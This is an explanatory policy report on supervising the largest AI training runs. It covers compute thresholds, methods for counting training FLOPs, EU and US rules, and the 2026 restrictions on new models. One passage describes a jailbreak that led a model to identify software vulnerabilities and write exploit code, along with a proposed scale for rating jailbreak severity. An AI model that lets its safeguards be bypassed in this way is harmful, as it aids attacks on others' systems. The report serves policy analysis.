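# Supervising the Largest AI Training Runs: Specialised Oversight Bodies and Shared Technical Standards

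## What vertical supervision and shared technical conventions mean

Vertical supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) is a form of regulation in which a specialised body oversees one narrow class of systems, here those that took the most computing power to build. Proposals for it usually also require the supervised developers to follow common technical rules, for instance on how to measure computing power or report test results. Little of this is law. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models above a computing-power threshold. No federal statute in the United States puts the largest models under a dedicated supervisor, and the presidential order of June 2026, which comes nearest to doing so, makes participation voluntary for developers.

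### Models, training runs and FLOPs

A modern AI model consists mainly of parameters, a very large collection of numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. Engineers set these numbers by running a program that feeds the model huge amounts of data, usually text. The program compares the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one, then adjusts the parameters so that later predictions are slightly better. The training run is the computation that repeats this step until the model is finished.

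Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The figure is a total for the whole run, unlike a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second without a pause would take about 3,200 years to complete 10^26 of them, and a hundred thousand such chips working together would take a little under twelve days.

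A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model can drop out of the class when better ones appear. Some writers also include danger in the definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that set out much of the idea, uses the term for highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a given model has such an ability.

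### Horizontal and vertical regulation

Legislators can write one comprehensive law for the many uses of AI, which the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the horizontal approach. Or they can write separate rules for particular applications or types of AI, the vertical approach. The EU's AI Act leans horizontal. It sorts applications into four tiers of risk, bans the worst, such as social scoring, places requirements on high-risk uses such as hiring, requires transparency from chatbots and leaves most other uses to voluntary measures. China began with the vertical approach, writing one regulation for recommendation algorithms and another for synthetic content such as deepfakes. Each regulation included rules that would not have made sense for the other technology. The first protected delivery drivers from overly demanding workloads, and the second required consent from people whose faces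 or voices a provider manipulated.

Both systems mix vertical and horizontal regulation. China requires developers under both regulations to file with the same algorithm registry, and the EU's horizontal law includes a vertical element, a minimum compute threshold for general-purpose models.

In the debate over frontier AI, "vertical" has a narrower sense than Carnegie's. It refers to rules for models selected mainly by the compute used to train them, regardless of what customers do with them. This suits a technology with no fixed use, since developers offer these models through chatbots and programming interfaces, and other firms build them into all kinds of products. But it has the same weaknesses that the Carnegie Endowment found in vertical regulation generally. Separate regimes can form a patchwork that is expensive to comply with, and companies will outmatch regulators that lack technical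 and financial resources. The case for a specialised supervisor is partly a response to this lack of resources.

### Requirements and conventions

A legal duty to manage severe risks is a high-level requirement. It sets a goal for developers but doesn't specify how to establish that they have met it. A low-level convention settles one technical detail, such as which arithmetic operations to include in a compute total and how to count them. Such a convention doesn't itself require anything about safety, and few people outside the field would have an opinion about it.

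A supervisor needs an agreed method for counting training compute. Suppose the duty to manage severe risks begins at 10^26 FLOPs, and a developer's total is 1.1 × 10^26 if it includes some preparatory runs and 0.9 × 10^26 if it doesn't. Without an agreed method, the developer can choose which total to report, and the supervisor cannot establish that the duty applies or compare this developer with a rival that counted the other way.

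The AI Act works on the same principle. Its "essential requirements" for each tier are vague, and developers can most easily satisfy them by following technical standards, meaning conventions or required practices that a recognised body has written down and adopted. According to the Carnegie Endowment, these standards turn the law's general provisions into precise requirements. Whoever writes them therefore decides a good part of what the law demands. Carnegie also warns that industry has historically driven the standards process, and that if industry-dominated bodies set weak standards, the regulation itself becomes weak.

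### Why single out the largest runs

The underlying worry is what models can do, so a threshold based on compute needs justifying. The best justification is probably timing. Anderljung and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict which models will turn out to have dangerous capabilities, and that these can go undetected even after training. But a developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use before it starts. A rule that applies before or during training therefore has to be based on something like compute.

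A compute threshold also covers very few firms. Thomas wrote in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that only a handful of models on the market exceed 10^26 FLOPs. A small expert staff could come to know each of their developers well, but not every company that builds a product on top of a model. Thomas argues that taking part in a regulatory body would cost a developer far less than compute at this scale, so the expense would fall on companies that can afford it. The largest runs are also harder to conceal than a program on a laptop, because using a hundred thousand chips for days or weeks requires buildings, electricity and cooling, though how much an outsider could learn from these is a difficult question.

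Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but, as Thomas concedes, FLOPs measure the scale of training, not what the resulting model can do. Better data or a new algorithm can bring a model to the state of the art with less compute. A compute threshold also misses small specialised systems that are dangerous by design, such as a model built to search for toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately exclude these systems and would leave them to more targeted rules.

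For these reasons both works treat compute as a first filter. Anderljung and colleagues want regulators to refine it over time, and Thomas wants the supervising agency eventually to replace it with a test of capability. Compute seems fit for the modest role of identifying which models are worth examining, but any further judgement about those models has to come from the examination.

### The three building blocks of 2023

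The 2023 white paper had 24 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. The paper started from three features that make frontier models hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, a developer cannot easily prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and capabilities spread quickly from one developer or user to others.

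In response they proposed three building blocks:

- processes for setting standards, to work out what frontier developers should have to do;
- registration and reporting, so that regulators can see what is under development;
- mechanisms to ensure compliance with the standards.

For the third block, they considered options ranging from voluntary certification, the mildest, through a supervisory authority with power to identify and punish violations, to requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model or even to develop one. They called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough without government involvement. They also admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulatory use.

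The three blocks depend on one another. Even an authority with strong powers needs reports to know where to look and standards to hold developers to. The events of summer 2026 showed what can happen when a government intervenes without any of them properly in place.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other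 trusted partners", and work with officials to select those partners.

The text ties the 30 days to the release to trusted partners, which comes before public release. News reports, including Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, have described the 30 days as running up to public release. The section states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

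An earlier draft of the order would reportedly have asked for a longer window of up to 90 days, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The White House pulled that draft on 21 May after the president reportedly raised concerns about competition with China. The Commerce Department already ran a voluntary testing programme through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had joined it, as Insurance Journal reported in *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

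The order does little compared with the building blocks of 2023. It provides for a benchmark the public cannot see and voluntary disclosure, with no means of compelling anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. The order also uses a classified cyber test, rather than compute, to determine which models it covers, so a developer planning a training run cannot work out in advance whether the resulting model will be covered.

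### Two improvised restrictions

Ten days after the signing, the government restricted a model by other means. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On the afternoon of 12 June, the company received an export control directive that suspended access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

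The trigger was a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models, found that they could do the same, and judged the finding minor. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, so most of the detailed public account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the matter down.

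Still, the two sides disagreed about the severity of a jailbreak, which nobody had an agreed way to measure. Anthropic wrote that the industry has no consensus on how to describe it, and that governments therefore have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". The lack of this low-level convention contributed to a commercial model being withdrawn from all its users.

Anthropic then began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first. Officials might not have accepted that score in June, but they would have had a specific number to dispute.

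The restriction ended in stages. Anthropic trained a new automated filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

By then a second model was under restriction. On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 series and, at the government's request, limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The group numbered roughly 20, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI tested the models further, and OpenAI released them to the public on 9 July.

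Accounts differ on what exactly the government did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a green light, while a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that timing rests entirely with the companies. The official was right about the text of the June order. In practice, though, the voluntary request carried a good deal of force. OpenAI received it while its rival's flagship was still off the market, and industry representatives told Politico, according to The Next Web, that they were afraid even to press the White House for clarity.

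### From improvisation to proposals

Executives whose industry had backed deregulation now wanted formal rules. One described the situation to Politico as "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also called for legislation, arguing that executive measures are as easy to undo as to make.

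Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* that within weeks the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all publicly supported outside testing for a small class of frontier models. Their proposals differ. Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, favour an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Axios also reported that critics fear such rules would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle certification.

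The voluntary framework did not clear up the uncertainty. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, when the network ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that outsiders could not tell which models it covers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their test material classified but publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they face review. A compute screen would work only if every developer counted compute the same way.

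## How training compute is counted

Developers have to estimate the total compute of a training run, either from the model's design or from the chips that trained it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the Act. Unlike the threshold, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

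*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed method. Four outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Their method is advice and does not represent the Commission's position. It differs from the guidelines on several points that can change the compute total considerably.

### Estimating from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, so each parameter costs two operations. This is the forward pass, and it produces the model's prediction. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to correct the parameters. That costs about four operations per parameter, two to carry the error back through the model and two to calculate the parameter's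 own correction. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOPs, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A hypothetical model with 10^12 parameters, trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens, would need about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOPs.

The formula fits a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and N should include only these active parameters. The best-known kind, a "mixture-of-experts" model, consists partly of separate subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them. If the invented model had 5 × 10^12 parameters but used 10^12 for each token, its total would still be 1.2 × 10^26. A developer that put the full parameter count into the formula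 would get 6 × 10^26.

The formula also leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the text. This computation grows as texts get longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Meta trained that model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, and the error would be larger for a model trained mainly on much longer ones.

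### Estimating from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × time in seconds

The manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer runs 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOPs.

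Utilisation is the main source of uncertainty in this estimate. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. Over that range, the same chips running for the same 90 days would perform between 0.8 × 10^26 and 2.3 × 10^26 FLOPs, crossing 10^26 at about 26% utilisation.

One of the European Commission's own examples is just as sensitive. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, the Commission had to assume the utilisation. It chose 50% and arrived at about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOPs, slightly above the 10^23 it uses as one sign that a model is general-purpose. Assuming 45% would have put the model slightly below that level.

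Developers can also measure utilisation in more than one way. To save memory, they often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The chips perform this extra work, but the Commission lets developers leave it out of their totals. If a developer repeated the whole forward pass, the six operations in the formula would become eight, and the invented model's total would rise from 1.2 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^26. Two developers could therefore report different totals for identical runs if one measured how busy its chips were and the other measured how fast they processed the training data.

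Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, mainly because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design and data. But it produces only a single total, so a developer cannot tell how much to subtract for the activities on the Commission's list of exclusions unless it ran them on separate chips.

### How much error is acceptable

When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both and would take the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together. If the invented figures of 1.2 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^26 described the same run, the official total would be about 1.4 × 10^26. (The study's annex calls for the harmonic mean instead, apparently a slip, which gives the same answer here to two significant figures.)

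The European Commission is more lenient. A developer may use any method, provided that it documents its assumptions and that, in its own best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. This margin is sensible for a forecast, but it is smaller than the average gap between the two methods, and a developer near the threshold can choose whichever method gives the lower number. A developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOPs when the true figure was slightly over 10^25. Requiring both estimates would make that harder, but developers would have to disclose more about their models.

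Erben and colleagues would let developers leave minor activities out of detailed tracking if these together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for them. They argue that 20% is within the measurement error and that thresholds are set in powers of ten. This is fine for a run of 5 × 10^25, but leaving out just under 20% of a run of 1.2 × 10^25 would bring the reported figure below the EU threshold.

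### What belongs in the total

All of this assumes agreement on which computation to count. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, counts whatever a developer does to make a model more capable before deploying it. Its examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and the production of synthetic data. The Commission's general rule is therefore to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

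Erben and colleagues count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader test, which counts all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, except compute behind resources that were already freely available and compute used only to reduce risks to society.

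In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts can take far more compute than adjusting the parameters. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOPs and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would have missed over 99% of the compute.

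Their test includes both parts, because the moves depended on the model's state at the time. The Commission's guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, but their general rule appears to lead to the same result, though it excludes training separate scoring models. These rules matter more as developers shift compute to the later stages of training. Erben and colleagues put the share of those stages at about 20% for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and admit that a year earlier they would probably not have expected it.

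The two European methods conflict on synthetic data. When a developer trains on text that another model wrote, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, unless the data are publicly accessible. If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would normally exclude all compute used to generate data that could be reused to train other models, though they acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting it. They argue that an auditor often cannot tell which model wrote a dataset, and that a company that makes its own data should be treated the same as one that buys them.

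The choice of rule can decide whether a run crosses a threshold. Suppose a model with 10^12 active parameters trains on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, which uses 9 × 10^25 FLOPs. An older model of the same size generated 10^13 tokens, and the best tenth of them are included in the training data. Generating tokens needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so it used 2 × 10^25 FLOPs. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOPs under the Commission's rule and 0.9 × 10^26 under the experts' rule.

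As worded, the Commission's exception for public data seems to let a developer exclude the compute used to produce a dataset from its total by publishing the dataset. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators count open resources that the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within the previous six months.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Casper and colleagues consider the teacher's training the most important item that a narrow count can omit. They point to DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek partly distilled from R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 left out the cost of training R1. They also credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version excludes the teacher's training.

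Suppose the hypothetical model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOPs generates 10^12 tokens for a student model with 10^11 parameters, and the student trains on 10^13 tokens in all. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 FLOPs and generating the teacher's tokens takes another 2 × 10^24. The total of 8 × 10^24 is below the EU threshold, but it would exceed 10^26 if the teacher's training counted. Excluding that training is defensible because the same run would otherwise count again for every student, including very weak ones. But the exclusion makes compute a poor guide to what a distilled model can do. Erben and colleagues would also exclude the training of a fixed teacher and count only the compute it uses to help train the student, and they list distillation among their unsolved problems.

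Both European methods leave out experiments that the developer discards. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as research that leads to a more efficient training technique. Casper and colleagues object that this lets developers omit a substantial part of the compute used to develop a model. They are right about the amount, but a single experiment may inform a dozen later models, and any way of dividing its compute among them would be arbitrary. The exclusion seems reasonable as long as no parameters or data from the failed run end up in the final model.

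**Merged models.** Developers sometimes average the parameters of several models, or build a larger model out of existing ones. The Commission counts the compute that went into all the combined parameters. For averaged models, Erben and colleagues count the compute for any shared starting model once, then add the compute from each version's separate training.

The experts would count only the largest component of a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models. A combination of ten models trained with 10^25 FLOPs each would then count as 10^25 FLOPs, whereas the Commission's wording suggests 10^26. They doubt that such a combination gains capabilities in proportion to the total compute. They concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, and would reconsider it if that happened.

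Once a model's main training run has started, the Commission treats everything the original developer does to the model, including fine-tuning after release, as part of the same model. Updates can therefore push a model over the threshold. As a rule of thumb, a different company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the hypothetical 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model, that means more than 4 × 10^25 FLOPs.

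If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOPs, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, that is one-twelfth of the limit that applies when the figure is known. Both limits are far above the compute ordinarily used for fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common stage of fine-tuning for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, roughly 1% of its pre-training compute.

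**Low-precision arithmetic.** Chips can work faster if they store each number with fewer digits, and halving the precision typically doubles the number of operations per second. Both European methods count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues justify this by noting that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at full and half precision. A developer using the hardware method must still use the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training, or the estimate will be off by a factor of two or more.

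The experts depart from this principle for models that replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. They suggest that the six in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16, which would reduce the hypothetical model's training compute from 1.2 × 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOPs. But they derive the 0.16 from energy savings, not from a count of operations. A supervisor should probably not accept this reduction without a separate argument that the model is also less capable.

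### When a developer must notify

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold of 10^25 FLOPs or it becomes known that the model will. Because developers allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the developer must keep monitoring its compute use during training and for the rest of the model's life. In the notification, the developer gives the estimate in FLOPs to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated.

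A developer that makes its estimate the day before training could therefore notify on time even after the run has started. Erben and colleagues propose requiring notice when the developer commits its chips to a final design. They considered earlier points, such as the planning of the data centre 3 to 12 months ahead, but found the estimates too uncertain at that stage, while notice after training comes too late for prevention. Their study gives inconsistent figures for how early the commitment comes, from a few days to four weeks before training. They would also ask for a fuller report after training and another once the model is final. These proposals do not work well for a developer that trains its models continuously, because there is no single moment of commitment.

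The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

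### What a convention can settle

For many of these disputes, agreeing on one rule matters more than finding the best one. These include whether to count recomputation, how to define utilisation and which average to take. Once every developer follows the same rule, a legislator can raise or lower the threshold to suit. Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation need more care, because they can change a total by a large factor and developers can rearrange their work to exploit whatever rule applies.

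Other disputes depend on facts that a formula can't provide. Someone has to judge whether an experiment contributed nothing beyond what its designers learned from it, or whether a test was "purely diagnostic", as the Commission's exclusion for evaluations requires. The exemption that Casper and colleagues want for safety work would require similar judgements. Erben and colleagues oppose such an exemption because safety training often makes a model more capable too.

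Casper and colleagues' best answer to this problem is an itemised report. For each activity, the developer would state its purpose, the calculation, the resulting compute and the reasons for any exclusion. A supervisor could then add back an item it thought the developer had wrongly left out, or recalculate old totals when the rules change, neither of which is possible with a single total to two significant figures. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the reports would take developers time and that a leak could expose commercial secrets.

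The counting rules should also be limited, because each rule added to close a loophole makes the count harder, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives ease of use as the main reason AI laws rely on compute thresholds. For a run several times above or below the threshold, most of the smaller items don't change which side it falls on. Detailed accounts are worth demanding from the few developers whose totals fall close to the threshold, and from those whose models gain much of their ability from compute that the total leaves out.

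## Which developers and models are covered

Even when developers count compute the same way, legislators have to decide how much of it brings a company under supervision, or whether to use another trigger. Existing laws start from training compute. Some proposals would instead test what a model can do, and others would select companies by size. All of these approaches would cover the biggest laboratories, but they would differ in their coverage of small companies with very capable models and of firms that build on someone else's model.

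### Thresholds in laws and bills

The EU's AI Act uses the lower of the two common compute thresholds, 10^25 FLOPs. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it does. Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, and the Commission can also designate models below it. But Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that the presumption will probably decide most cases in practice, because the Commission has few staff to evaluate models and 10^25 FLOPs is a clear cutoff.

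American states have set the compute threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" with some basic duties. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

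New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law also applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

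Congress has passed nothing equivalent. On 4 December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal proposals for frontier AI. One of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), had three tiers of developers in its July text, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. The lowest tier covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs. A "large" developer also had to have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. The thresholds for a "very large" developer were $5 billion and $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts roughly five companies that meet them.

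The lowest tier has no revenue requirement, which fixes a mistake in an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026. That draft set a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any duties under the act. California has a milder version of this gap, since such a laboratory would have only the basic duties there.

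The number of models above each threshold is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates compute from outside, listed three models above 10^26 FLOPs in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS. On these figures, the EU threshold covers about six times as many models as the American one, and CSIS concludes that California's law would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI.

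Epoch AI's list of three models is probably incomplete, because developers seldom publish their training compute and Epoch AI can count only the models whose compute it can estimate. All three models date from 2025, and none is from Anthropic or Google. The Washington Examiner names Anthropic among the companies that the Illinois law covers.

### The case against compute

Reasoning models are the strongest evidence that training compute is a poor guide to capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. o1 outperformed every other frontier model in mathematics and coding, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many of them.

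That same month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) judge in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Newsom similarly warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

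A reasoning model can also do better on many tasks without further training if it has more compute for each question, and none of that compute counts towards the threshold. A model with 10^11 active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOPs per token. If it writes a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand, the compute for one answer rises from 2 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^17 FLOPs. Developers can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model just because each member took less compute to train.

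Distillation causes a similar problem. The first version of New York's RAISE Act tried to address it by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Legislators later removed the clause. CSIS suggests they realised that developers might find other ways to make small models powerful, and that the clause would not have covered those models.

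More efficient training could undermine the threshold altogether. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a covered model to discover a much better design, then trains a successor that stays below the threshold. Should the law cover the successor because of where its design came from? What if human researchers did half the work, or if the successor goes on to discover a third design? States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in another.

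A fixed threshold will also cover too many models, because ordinary ones will pass 10^26 FLOPs as compute gets cheaper. A supervisor with few experts will then spend its time on these ordinary models. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls a bare FLOP count "both over- and under-broad" as a way of assessing risk.

Caputo went further in January 2025 and argued that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, might be reaching its limits for lack of data. Developers have kept getting better models from pretraining since then, so that part of the argument is out of date. The objection to compute thresholds still holds, because other methods clearly add capabilities that total training compute doesn't reflect.

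### Compute as a first filter

These are good reasons not to treat compute as a measure of danger, but weaker reasons to stop using it to choose which models to examine first, since developers still know how much compute they plan to use before training begins. In its comments on California's draft policy report, the legal research institute LawAI called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommended capability evaluations as a complement.

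The example of o1-mini is also a weaker objection to the threshold than it seems, because OpenAI is a covered developer if it trains any model above the threshold, and a supervisor that already knows the company can ask about its smaller models. This works only if the supervisor's powers cover the whole company. California's requirement to publish a safety framework applies only to a developer's frontier models, so a powerful small model could still fall outside it. A separate company that never trains a large model is harder to deal with, because the supervisor may not know that it exists.

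California's law sets useful criteria for choosing a definition. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and favour ones that a developer can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first criterion well and the other two passably. A capability test almost inevitably fails the first, because a model must be trained before its capabilities can be tested.

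### Testing what a model can do

Hassabis proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that a new standards body choose and regularly update a set of benchmarks. A model that scored above certain thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". Google would start with a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, but wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the proposed industry regulator, FARO, to replace it promptly. The new test would assess whether a model can meaningfully facilitate cyberattacks or give expert-level help in creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

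The two plans could cover quite different sets of models. If the benchmarks keep pace with the best models, as Hassabis intends, a model can drop out of the class when better ones appear, even if it could still help someone make a weapon. Google's test is tied to particular harms, so the class would grow as efficient training allowed more companies to build models with the same abilities. Google's fixed test makes more sense for a regime aimed at severe risks, but it could leave a small expert body with dozens of developers to supervise.

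Under both plans, someone must test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. Caputo raised this problem for the EU, asking whether the Commission must evaluate every general-purpose model to find out which ones pose systemic risk. Without a simpler filter, a supervisor would have to test a very large number of models or rely on developers to come forward.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has an incentive not to investigate. This would be especially harmful because the public relies on developers' own research for much of what it knows about these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept a cautiously worded trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities. The incentive not to investigate is much weaker for a developer that the law already covers on other grounds, which is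 another reason to combine a capability test with other criteria.

The proposals also differ on who sets the test. Thomas points out that membership in an industry regulator determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, so established companies would want to draw the boundary to suit themselves. He would have the government supervisor set the threshold and the industry body only advise. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body would set it, though its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives.

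### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that spend a lot on frontier AI, regardless of which models they train. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and they would also consider a threshold based on compute spending alone.

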